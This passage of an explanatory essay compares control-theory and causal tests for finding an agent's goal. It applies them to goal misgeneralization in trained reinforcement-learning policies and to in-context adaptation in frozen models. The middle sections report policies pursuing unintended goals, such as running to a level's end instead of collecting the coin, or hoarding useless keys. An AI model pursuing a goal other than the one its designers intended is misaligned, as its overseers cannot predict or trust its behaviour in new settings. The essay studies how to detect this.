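It is less clear that she learns anything new. According to *Levels of Control*, people take a while to learn to regain control after a reversal, and the results are clearest once people are well practised. A practised person may already have a rule for each direction of the mouse and switch between them. If so, she is like the thermostat that checks its own wiring, and whether her policy changes depends on what the modeller counts as its input.

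A slow loop can also act on a fast one without any learning. Marken describes a demonstration from 1960 in which a person holds out an arm while an experimenter presses down lightly on it. She has to lower her arm as soon as she feels a sharper push. Her arm always pushes up briefly before it moves down, because the fast loop resists the push before a slower loop can change its reference value. The slower loop changes where the arm should be, but not how the fast loop corrects errors.

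### How the causal researchers treat speed

MacDermott and colleagues suggest extending the causal framework with mechanism interventions at different timescales, which would let researchers measure how quickly an agent adapts. They also borrow a ladder of agents from Daniel Dennett. Applied to the mouse on the ice, its rungs are:

- *Darwinian* agents adapt by evolution. If the cheese is usually on the right, mice born with a habit of going right leave more young.
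- *Skinnerian* agents adapt by experience. A mouse tries both directions and repeats what worked.
- *Popperian* agents adapt by planning. A mouse works out where each choice would take it before it moves.
- *Gregorian* agents learn from others. Another mouse shows it where the cheese is.

Higher rungs usually allow faster adaptation, but they do so through different processes. Natural selection and trial and error both depend on failures, whereas a planner can change its policy before anything goes wrong. If a tone warned Marken's participants of each reversal, they could probably learn to switch direction in time to avoid the runaway. The causal definition would count this as adaptation, but it would be hard to call it error correction, since no error would have occurred. The two tests therefore differ for at least some agents.

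The comparison works better for agents that learn from repeated experience. Kenton and colleagues merged the rounds of their bandit to get a graph without time steps. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) generalises this idea. It starts with a model of every time step and adds *update edges*, arrows from object-level variables to mechanisms, which earlier mechanised graphs did not have. It allows an update edge only if the object-level variable directly affects the mechanism at every later step, because a shorter-lived effect could pass through object-level variables instead.

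In the thesis's main example, a system receives a signal of 0 or 1, chooses 0 or 1, and gets a reward of 0 or 1. The probability that it makes the same choice the next time it receives that signal goes up by 0.05 if the choice earned a reward and down by 0.05 if it didn't. A parameter *r* determines how the reward depends on the signal and the choice. The best policy is to choose the opposite of the signal if *r* is above 0.25 and to copy the signal if *r* is below 0.25.

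Ånestrand then removes the history of learning and keeps only the outcomes in which the policy has stopped changing and the other variables have settled into a stable pattern. The resulting *temporally abstracted model* has an arrow from the reward's mechanism to the policy, because changing *r* changes the policy that learning settles on. This arrow summarises many rounds of a loop in which the policy affects the choice, the choice affects the reward, and the reward affects the policy.

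However, a policy can change slowly without controlling anything. Ånestrand points out that a mechanism may converge without optimising anything, or may reach the same value in every environment. An experimenter who only saw a policy change and then settle couldn't rule out either case.

Both traditions also depend on a difference in speed between the two processes. Marken argues that lower loops must work faster than the higher loops that use them. The model in Ånestrand's thesis requires a policy to stay constant once learning has converged, and Ånestrand suggests treating a person who keeps drastically changing her mind as part of the environment. Ånestrand also asks whether a person's policy changes as she accumulates memories, or whether she has one nearly constant policy for using them. If learning never stops and affects behaviour immediately, the model provides no clear point at which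 to separate the two processes.

### An error that the policy never perceives

In Ashby's and Powers's accounts, the organism senses the variables that drive its learning. Neural networks usually learn differently. The trainer defines a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network is doing, and computes its *gradient*, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. In the simplest method, an algorithm then adjusts each weight *w* by

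*w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the loss and η sets the size of the step. For a small enough step, this reduces the loss faster than moving the same distance in any other direction, so it avoids much of the waste of a random search.

The training run forms a feedback loop, because the weights affect the loss and the loss determines the next change to the weights. But the network doesn't have to perceive the loss for this to work. Ånestrand analyses a standard actor-critic algorithm in which the actor chooses actions using only the current state and its own weights. After each action, the algorithm computes

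δ = *R* + γ*v*(*S*′) − *v*(*S*)

Here *R* is the reward, *S* and *S*′ are the states before and after the action, *v* is the critic's estimate of how much reward will follow from a state, and γ determines how much later rewards count. A positive δ means the action turned out better than the critic predicted, so the algorithm makes the actor more likely to repeat it. The algorithm uses δ to update the actor's weights, but neither δ nor the reward is an input to the actor.

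The reward therefore affects the policy during training but not necessarily afterwards. Falsifying the reward throughout a training run may produce a different policy, but falsifying it while a frozen policy is running changes nothing, because the policy has no sensor for it. The test for the controlled variable could still show that the frozen policy controls something it perceives, such as its distance from a maze's exit.

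Minimizing a loss also differs from keeping it at a reference value. A thermostat that can heat and cool corrects the temperature whether the room is too warm or too cold. Gradient training doesn't push the loss back up when it falls below some target. Reorganization is closer to control, since it stops once the critical variables are back at their reference levels.

### When the slow loop is gone

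An organism can start reorganizing again whenever its critical variables leave their acceptable range, because it keeps the system that does the reorganizing, whereas a frozen policy no longer has such a system.

A controller can also do well without ever having a learning loop. *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games* (Gulrez and Mansell, 2021) describes a program built from four nested control loops that keeps the paddle in line with the ball. Its best score on Breakout was 862, compared with 401 for DQN, a reinforcement-learning agent that had trained on 10 million frames. The program needed no training because its designers had worked out which distance to control and how to control it with the buttons. If someone swapped the left and right buttons, it would probably drive the paddle away from the ball for the rest of the game. Gulrez and Mansell suggest that reorganization could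 later tune such a program.

A retraining test produces a second policy, often from new random weights, so the frozen policy still lacks the slower feedback loop of learning. Marken's participants lost control and then regained it, but neither policy has done this. The test therefore doesn't show that the policy in use would recover if the effects of its actions changed.

Even an organism that keeps both loops may pursue a different goal with each. Powers wrote that reorganization ends when behaviour restores the critical variables "as a side-effect", so the variable that behaviour controls need not be the one that drove the learning. Suppose low blood sugar drives reorganization in an infant until she seeks sweet tastes. An experimenter who disturbed the taste of her food during a meal would find that she controls sweetness. If artificial sweetener replaced the sugar in every sweet food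 for several months, she might learn to seek something else that raised her blood sugar.

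## Which test finds the goal when training instils the wrong one?

A trained AI system can learn the wrong goal, like the infant who learned to seek sweetness instead of sugar. In *goal misgeneralization*, a policy stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They distinguished it from a failure of capability, in which a policy does nothing sensible in the new setting. To show that the difference is measurable, they applied Orseau and colleagues' method for telling agents from devices to artificial paths across a grid. The method gave paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, compared with about 7% for paths that mostly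 wandered at random.

### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of each level and dies if it hits an obstacle. The only reward comes from collecting a coin at the far right.

Langosco and colleagues trained a policy on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. They then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The policy still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

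Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their policy on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The policy ignored coins but still collected the coin in 59.13% of the levels. A crude program that only ever moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained policy did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, the character ran past the coin and then kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin still visible behind it.

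### Retraining with the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues in effect ran a retraining test by training a series of policies, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of the training levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels made the policy much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from widening the range of positions. A policy trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of each level then collected coins anywhere in new levels.

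| Training levels | Behaviour when the coin is at the right end | Behaviour when the coin is somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Coin always at the right end | Runs right and gets the coin | Runs right, often missing the coin |
| Coin in varied places | Gets the coin | Usually gets the coin |

The difference between the two policies suggests that the goal is to collect coins. Running right works well if the coins are always at the right end, but looking for them works better if they aren't. The goal of collecting coins therefore explains both policies, whereas the goal of reaching the right end explains only the original one. Collecting coins is the correct goal to attribute to the training process, since only coins ever earned a reward.

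That answer is wrong for the original policy. In the levels that policy trained on, running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour either. Kenton and colleagues' theorem assumes that an agent breaks such ties consistently, but not that it breaks them the way its designers would like. Langosco and colleagues expect training to settle on whichever goal is easier to learn, so a policy can become skilled without learning the goal its designers intended.

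Armstrong and colleagues showed that little extra information was needed to identify the intended goal. Their system used unrewarded images from levels with the coin moved to form two hypotheses about what the reward had been for, reaching the right end or getting the coin. After a person indicated which was correct, the system trained on that hypothesis and collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% when it pursued the average of the two.

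Training can also turn a means into an end. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a policy was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the policy still collected all the keys before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the corner of the screen. In training, keys led to reward only by opening chests, so they should count as a means under Kenton and colleagues' conditions for a terminal edge, but the trained policy pursued keys it didn't need.

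### Disturbing the policy with its weights frozen

An experimenter running the disturbance test on the original policy might first guess that it controls the character's distance from the coin. She moves the coin behind the character, which increases the distance. The character doesn't turn back, so she rejects the guess.

The coin was always next to the wall at the end of the level, so Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall to test whether the policy was heading for it. The character reached the wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time, so the policy was not trying to stay by the wall.

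The same training run also produced a critic. It predicted the most future reward just before the wall, where the coin used to be, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. Only the actor chooses moves, so testing the critic would have led to a wrong prediction of the deployed policy's behaviour.

"Moving right" doesn't fit easily into Perceptual Control Theory, because the policy has no particular position to restore. If the experimenter pushed the character back ten squares, it would presumably run right again. But Armstrong and colleagues' crude program would do the same without using the screen, so recovering from the push isn't enough to show control. The experimenter needs a disturbance that calls for a different action, such as a new pit in the character's path. The crude program would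 often fall in, while the trained policy would usually jump over. That would be evidence that the policy uses the screen to keep moving right, as Romeo finds a way round the wall.

Some policies have no single goal to find. Langosco and colleagues also trained policies to guide a mouse through mazes with the cheese always in or near the top right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, ran one of these policies in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. The mouse went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Always predicting the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time, while predictions based on three distances in the maze were right 82.4% of the time. One of these distances was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which helped predict the mouse's choice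 even after accounting for the number of steps needed to reach it.

An experimenter who moved the cheese in only one maze could therefore conclude that the policy's goal was the cheese or the corner, depending on the maze. She would need to repeat the test in many mazes and report when the policy pursues each goal.

Mini and colleagues also changed what the network registered without changing the maze, much like shining a lamp on a thermostat's sensor. They found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer partway through the network tracked the location of the cheese. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 values to a high number often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze.

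In another experiment, they replaced the activity of all 11 channels with activity recorded in a different maze. The policy's preferred move where the routes parted changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. These channels therefore help to steer the mouse mainly by tracking the cheese. Moving the actual cheese steered the mouse more reliably than editing the channels, so the network probably tracks the cheese in other ways too.

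### Is the policy indifferent or blind?

In a disturbance test, an inability can look like a lack of interest. The CoinRun policy may run past a coin because nothing in the network distinguishes the coin from the background.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence for this explanation. The team trained helper policies to decide at each step whether the CoinRun policy or an expert should choose the next move. A helper that saw the screen called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A second helper, which saw only the CoinRun policy's internal representation of the screen, called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges, where coins often lay.

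Trinh and colleagues suggest that the internal representation doesn't include the coin. The evidence is indirect, since the second helper did well by watching for ledges and may never have needed to learn to find the coin. But the suggestion fits the critic's predictions, which were the same with and without a coin.

The test correctly rejects the coin as the goal whether the policy is indifferent to the coin or can't see it, but the reason matters for predicting what the policy will do next. If a policy pursues some kind of object but can't always see it, a clearer image will change its behaviour.

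Another maze experiment shows how this can mislead. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse in a maze game to reach a yellow line, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring the line's original colour to its shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the game shrinks each image before the network receives it. Shrinking made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time, so in many mazes only one of the two objects may have been visible to the network.

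Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects to remove this difference and trained 100 new policies. Most of them still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

Their explanation is that images reach the network as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. A policy that has learned to find yellow lines in the green channel will respond to a green line in much the same way. A policy that relies on the red channel barely detects a green line, so it heads for the gem. The apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore largely an arbitrary choice of channel. This explanation is incomplete, because a policy's preference between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variance in its choice between the gem and the red line.

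The experimenter can reduce this problem by checking what the policy can do before testing what it prefers. In the maze, she could offer the red line on its own and see whether the mouse finds it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) includes such a check in its measure, which compares a system's performance with what the system could achieve by fully using its capabilities.

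### How much does retraining depend on chance and history?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 policies with the same procedure, varying only the random seed, which determined the network's initial weights and the mazes it trained on. Some policies preferred the green line and others the gem. An experimenter who retrained a policy once could therefore wrongly attribute a new preference to whatever she had changed.

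She can guard against this by also retraining many times without the change. Suppose 50 of 100 policies prefer the green line under the old conditions. If 55 of 100 prefer it under the new ones, the difference could easily be chance, but 95 of 100 would be strong evidence that the change mattered. The CoinRun result is less vulnerable to this, since Langosco and colleagues saw the same misgeneralization with several seeds.

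Rare outcomes are harder to catch by retraining. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 policies to reach a white line. Only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If this happens with one seed in 512, an experimenter who retrained 100 times would have an 82% chance of never seeing it. But if she had that policy, she could discover its preference by testing it in a few mazes that each contain a white gem and a yellow line.

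The result of retraining also depends on where it starts. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze policies to reach an object of a given colour and shape, then retrained most of them on a second object. They tested the policies on 276 pairs of objects. The policies' preferences were fairly coherent, in that a single ranking of the objects for each policy correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

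Policies still preferred the colour and shape of their first goal after training on the second, even when the second goal had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. Continuing to train the CoinRun policy with the coin moved therefore shows what that policy would become, including any traces of its old goal, whereas starting again with new random weights shows what the training process would have produced in the new levels.

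Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts a policy's preferences from its training history, using a few variables to represent how much the policy values each feature. The evidence so far comes from small mazes, but if such models worked for larger systems, an experimenter could estimate the result of a retraining test without running it.

The training method also affects which goal the policy learns. Suppose the coin is away from the right end in only 1% of levels. A policy that always runs right loses at most 1% of the average reward, so training to maximise that average does little to correct it. Training can instead concentrate on levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the policy gets. Levels where running right misses the coin have high regret, so the policy would train on them more often.

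*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training on randomly sampled levels with regret-based training in simple grid worlds. Policies trained on randomly sampled levels misgeneralized, while regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy that the theory recommends. The same change to the coin's position could therefore produce a coin-seeking policy under one training method but not another.

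### Scoring a policy by what a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* offers a third approach, which requires neither a disturbance nor retraining. It scores a fixed policy by how well a proposed goal predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues express the goal as a utility function *U* and construct a family of model policies that pursue it with different degrees of competence. Each model is as random as possible for the utility it achieves. For a single choice, a model picks option *d* after observing *o* with a probability proportional to

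exp(β × E[*U* | *d*, *o*])

Here E[*U* | *d*, *o*] is the expected utility of that option. If β is 0, the model chooses at random, and as β rises it picks the best option more reliably. The policy's score is

max over β of E[ln π_β(*d* | *o*) − ln(1/*n*)]

where π_β is the model policy, *n* is the number of options, and the average is over what the real policy observes and does. The score is therefore how much better the best-fitting model predicts the policy than random guessing does. For a series of choices, the terms add up.

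Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives going towards the cheese a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choice is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. For random guessing, the average is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

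CoinRun shows why the score may still need an experiment. Reduce the game to one choice between left and right, and suppose that the policy always goes right:

| Where the coin is | Score for wanting the coin | Score for wanting to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| On either side equally often | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always on the left | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the original levels, the score is the same whether the goal is reaching the coin or going right. Placing the coin at random separates the two goals, because the policy then moves towards the coin only half the time. Always placing it on the left doesn't separate them, because consistently avoiding something scores as high as consistently pursuing it. Adding a sign to the score would distinguish avoidance from pursuit, but the policy would then appear to be avoiding coins when it is only going right.

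*Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that its score describes behaviour only under the conditions tested. It suggests that interventions like Kenton and colleagues' might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but leaves this to future work. To learn about the CoinRun policy itself, the experimenter should move the coin without retraining it.

The score also depends on how easy a goal is to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues calculated it for the best possible policies in a small grid world. The policy scored 37.8 for pursuing its reward when there was one goal square and 16.8 when there were three, because more of the alternative policies would also have done well. For the same reason, collecting 59% of the coins is weak evidence that a policy is pursuing them when a policy that just runs right collects 55%.

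### Can any score be objective?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of this kind reveals an objective property of a system. Some of their objections use extreme cases, such as a maze with no cheese, where a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. In another, a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, so all its moves serve the goal of reaching the black hole equally well. They conclude that the measure fails to distinguish having a goal from being able to achieve it.

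The score would be 0 in both cases. MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, which doesn't necessarily mean there is no goal. This interpretation seems to be a sufficient answer for these examples.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about the detail of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it may want it now or later. Each experiment rules out some descriptions and leaves others. Letting the CoinRun character through the wall showed that the policy was not trying to stay at the wall, but it didn't show whether the policy would keep going right forever. This may not matter much in practice. Someone using the policy only has to distinguish goals that would lead to different behaviour where she will use it, though she may not know in advance what conditions there will be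 like.

They also point out that the score assumes a single agent. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on the other's policy. A mouse that moves away from the cheese might be bluffing or just have a poor sense of smell. Methods for solving such games exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

They think looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that a classifier given the raw weights failed to identify which task a network had learned. They argue that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways. Mini and colleagues' results suggest that this is too pessimistic for an individual network, since they found channels that tracked the cheese and used them to redirect the mouse. But they looked at activity in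 a network whose training they already knew, which is much easier than reading an unknown goal from weights.

Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing how systems behave in realistic simulations, without first deciding what their goals are. They accept that a simulation may become less relevant as people find new uses for a system. The simulation also has to include situations that can reveal the system's goal. The CoinRun policy trained on simulated levels for 200 million time steps, and none of those levels could have revealed that it wasn't pursuing the coin.

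## What changes when a frozen model adapts in context?

A model with frozen weights can do better on its tenth attempt at a task than on its first if its input then includes a record of the first nine. This is *in-context adaptation*, a change in the behaviour of a model with fixed weights that comes from the text or history in its input. It makes the two tests harder to separate, because an experimenter normally has to retrain a system to see its policy respond to a change in the effects of its actions, but a model that adapts in context may respond within a single run.

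### How fixed weights produce changing behaviour

Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write the policy of such a model as

π_θ(*a* | *o*, *C*)

The probability that a frozen model takes action *a* depends on the current observation *o* and the context *C*, which holds the history so far. The weights θ stay the same throughout, but the context grows with every step, so the same observation can lead to a different action later in the run.

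Some networks reread the whole context at each step. A *recurrent* network instead keeps a summary of the past in its memory. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, describe such a network with two functions:

*s*ₜ = *g*(*x*ₜ, *s*ₜ₋₁)

*y*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *s*ₜ₋₁)

The function *g* combines the latest input *x* with the old memory *s* to produce the new memory, and the function *f* uses the same *x* and *s* to produce an output *y*, such as an action. Training fixes *f* and *g*, and after that only the memory changes.

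In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network to use its memory for learning. They placed it in a series of randomly chosen environments, for several episodes each. Besides the usual observations, the network received its own last action, the reward and a signal that an episode had ended. It kept its memory between episodes and lost it only when the environment changed. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm slowly adjusted the weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes in an environment, so exploring in the first episode could be worthwhile if it led to more reward in later ones.

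With its weights frozen, the network did well on bandit problems it had never seen. Given 10 arms and 100 pulls, it earned 83.5 on average, compared with 49.9 for random choices and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method designed for such problems. On the hardest version, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, less than the Gittins index's 463.7. The same kind of network matched the Gittins index when Duan and colleagues trained it to copy that method's choices, so the shortfall came from the slow training algorithm rather than the network's memory.

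In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) count RL² as the first landmark among methods that adapt through memory. Other methods prepare a network to learn a new task with a few weight updates, which is closer to a very short retraining.

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) describes a different way to get the same ability. The researchers ran a reinforcement-learning algorithm on many tasks and recorded its attempts from first to last. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the next action from the history before it. Because the algorithm improves over the course of each record, an accurate prediction has to be slightly better than the play in the context. On a new task, the model's own attempts fill the context and its play improves in the same way. It needed less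 experience to improve than the algorithm it had learned from. However, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that models of this kind can suddenly get worse partway through a run.

OpenAI's robot hand was an early physical example. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained networks only in simulation, using a method that kept generating new and harder variations of the simulated world. The networks then controlled a real five-fingered hand. Those with memory showed "clear signs of emergent meta-learning at test time", meaning they adjusted to the hand and the cube while using them. When conditions changed mid-run, a network could recover without any change to its weights.

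A language model adapts through its prompt and the text that follows. Run and Ding count a response as in-context reinforcement learning only if the context contains evidence the model can use to improve its later decisions. Answering in French because the prompt asks for it doesn't qualify, but trying a command, reading the error message and then trying a better command comes much closer.

Unlike an ordinary actor, the RL² network receives its reward as an input, so false rewards would change its behaviour even with its weights frozen.

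### A fixed rule for two arms

A very small program can adapt in this sense. Arm A gives a reward on 80% of pulls and arm B on 20%. The program pulls the same arm again after a reward and switches arms otherwise. It stores only which arm it last pulled and whether it got a reward.

After pulling A, the program pulls A again with probability 0.8, because A pays that often. After pulling B, it switches to A with probability 0.8, because B fails to pay that often. Either way, the next pull is A with probability 0.8. The program earns 0.68 per pull on average, compared with 0.5 for choosing at random and 0.8 for always pulling A.

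If the experimenter swaps the two payoff rates, the program needs only one pull at the new rates to adjust, and from then on it chooses B 80% of the time. In general, if A pays with probability *a* and B with probability *b*, the share of pulls that go to A settles at

(1 − *b*)/((1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*))

| A pays | B pays | Share of pulls on A | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.68 |
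| 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 67% | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.20 |

For the program to count as an agent that wants payoffs, Kenton and colleagues require a terminal edge from the payoff rates to the policy. Suppose, as in their bandit example, that the policy is the share of pulls that go to each arm and includes earlier rounds. The swap has already shown that the policy responds to the payoff rates, and nothing lies downstream of the payoff, so the first condition holds, as it did for the cheese.

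The second condition is that the response must disappear when the choice of arm no longer affects the payoff. The experimenter can arrange this by giving both arms the same payoff rate. The program then splits its pulls 50/50, whether both arms pay 80% of the time or 20%. The arrow therefore meets both conditions, which makes the arm a decision and the payoff a utility.

This result depends on how she measures the policy. When both arms pay 80% of the time, the program stays on an arm for an average of 5 pulls before switching. When both pay 20% of the time, it stays for only 1.25. If she measured the policy by how often the program switches, it would still respond to the payoff rates when the choice of arm makes no difference, and the arrow would fail the second condition.

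The program also does well on something like the test for the controlled variable. If it kept pulling A 80% of the time after the swap, its average payoff would drop from 0.68 to 0.32. Instead, the payoff stays at 0.68 because the program switches to B. But the program has no reference value. If both arms began to pay every time, it would do nothing to bring its payoff back down to 0.68.

### Is the history an observation or part of the policy?

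Whether the program's policy changed depends on what the policy takes as input, as with the thermostat that checks its own wiring. If the last arm and its result count as observations, the policy is to repeat an arm after a payoff and switch otherwise. The swap didn't affect that rule, so there is no arrow and the program isn't an agent.

Zhang and colleagues describe transformers in two ways. One adds the context to the current state, so a fixed policy acts on a very detailed state. The other treats whatever the network computes from the context as "fast weights", which change at every step while the trained weights stay fixed. Both descriptions assign the same probability to every action, so watching the model can't tell us which is right.

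Kenton and colleagues' examples support different answers to whether a frozen system can be an agent. They say that a trained reinforcement-learning policy generally isn't an agent, because it is frozen. Yet they count their bandit algorithm as an agent, although its code is just as frozen as a network's weights and only its record of past pulls changes. If that record is part of the bandit algorithm's policy, it is hard to see why an RL² network's memory shouldn't be part of the network's policy, since the network performs the same task, sometimes better.

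One way to separate a model's policy from its observations is to use the boundaries between episodes. Kenton and colleagues assume that their mouse adapts based only on earlier episodes. By analogy, whatever a model remembers from earlier episodes belongs to its policy, while events in the current episode are observations. This works well for another of Duan and colleagues' tasks, in which a network searched for a target in a maze over several episodes. The best strategy was to explore in the first episode and head straight for the target afterwards. If the experimenter moved the target for all the episodes in a maze, a good network would take a different route from the second episode on, and the experimenter could count this as a new policy.

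However, she could treat all the episodes in one maze as a single long episode. The network loses its memory when it leaves the maze, so by this count it never adapts from one episode to the next. A language model leaves her even more options, because an episode could be one command, one task or a whole conversation. She should choose the episode boundary before running the test, since otherwise she could pick whichever one gives the verdict she prefers.

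Someone who only wants to know how the model will behave doesn't need to settle the question. She can measure which changes the model adjusts to, how long it takes to adjust and what makes it forget. These measurements don't depend on what we call the model's policy.

### Retraining, interacting and telling

The causal definition requires that a system can become aware of a changed mechanism. For a model that adapts in context, there are three ways to bring this about:

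| Route | What the experimenter does | What a new policy is evidence about | Why a capable system might not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains the system again with the change in place | The training process | Too little training, or an unlucky random seed |
| Interacting | Lets the frozen model act and see the results | The frozen model together with its memory | It never tries the action that would reveal the change |
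| Telling | Describes the change in words | How the frozen model uses descriptions | It misunderstands the message or doubts it |

The three can give different answers for the same system. The two-armed program responds to interaction but has no input for words. A language model might understand immediately when told that a switch now works backwards, yet fail to work this out from a long list of temperature readings.

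Adapting through interaction can also be slow, and a longer history can make it slower. Suppose a program estimates each arm's payoff rate as (payoffs + 1)/(pulls + 2), the standard estimate when every rate is considered equally likely at the start, and always pulls the arm with the higher estimate. After A has paid on 80 of 100 pulls and B on 2 of 10, the estimates are 0.79 and 0.25. The experimenter then swaps the arms' payoff rates. If A now pays on exactly 20% of pulls, its estimate takes 1,110 more pulls to fall to 0.25, whereas the program that remembers only its last pull adjusts after one.

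Run and Ding call such a history *stale*. The old pulls were good evidence before the swap, but the program can't detect that they no longer apply. Run and Ding recommend measuring how quickly a model recovers after a change, because its average reward can hide a long stretch of failure. A language model with the same record of pulls might recover at once if told to ignore everything before the swap.

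An experimenter can tell a language model about a change as easily as she can tell a person, but the wording matters. If she writes "the switch now cools the room", the model has to work out that it should reverse its use of the switch. If she writes "turn the switch off when the room is cold", she has supplied the new policy, and the model's compliance doesn't show whether it connects actions with their effects.

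She can also send the message without making the change, telling the model that the switch now cools the room but leaving the wiring alone. A model that relies on the message will start using the switch backwards, and the room will drift away from its set temperature. If the model notices the drift and goes back to its old rule, it can learn from both words and results. If it keeps following the message while the room freezes, it can learn of changes from words, but its behaviour no longer depends on what the switch really does.

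### Goals that come from a prompt

A language model's prompt works much like an external dial for setting its reference values, which organisms lack. Suppose a model runs the heating in a building, and its prompt asks it to keep a room at 18 °C. An experimenter who hasn't seen the prompt opens a window, and the model turns up the heater until the room is back at 18 °C. When she blocks the model's access to the thermometer, it can no longer keep the room at that temperature. She concludes that the model controls the temperature and that its reference value is 18 °C.

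She is right about that run, but a model with exactly the same weights will hold the room at 22 °C if the next prompt asks for it. The goal she found came from the prompt and will disappear with it. Opening the window a hundred times in the same conversation would make her more certain that the goal there is 18 °C, but it wouldn't tell her anything about the next conversation.

Human subjects also take on goals from other people. The people in Powers's tracking experiments held a cursor steady because he had asked them to, and most of them presumably never thought about it again. But they also had goals of their own, which they had before the experiment and kept after it. Disturbing the room temperature won't show whether a language model has anything comparable.

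To look for a standing goal, the experimenter can vary the prompt as well as the window. She might ask for 18 °C, 22 °C, the lowest possible heating bill and the coldest room the weather allows, and disturb the temperature under each prompt. If the model never lets the room fall below 5 °C, whatever she asks for, preventing frozen pipes becomes a plausible standing goal. She would have to check the whole context first, because developers often add instructions that users don't see, and one of these might be about the pipes.

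The model's standing goal could be to follow the prompt, with the temperature as a lower-level goal that serves it, just as the caller rings a doorbell in order to visit Aunt Mary. The experimenter can test this by disturbing something that matters only to the higher-level goal. For instance, the user might mention halfway through the day that she is cold. A model that only controls the temperature would stay at 18 °C, while one that is trying to serve the user might suggest a warmer setting.

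A goal supplied in the prompt can even disappear during a run. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the context has a fixed size, and once it is full, each new entry replaces the oldest one. If a heating system treated its prompt this way, it would eventually lose the request for 18 °C. The model might then let the room cool, although its weights and the weather had not changed.

The causal test has the same problem. When prompted to earn as many payoffs as possible from the two arms, a capable language model will mostly pull the better one. When prompted to earn as few as possible, it will mostly pull the worse one. In both cases, swapping the payoff rates changes its choices to match, so the goal the experimenter finds came from the prompt.

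### Was the adaptation prepared in training?

One objection to treating frozen models as agents is that they don't really work anything out while they run. On this view, the model carries out a calculation that training prepared in advance, much as a thermostat carries out its designers' plan.

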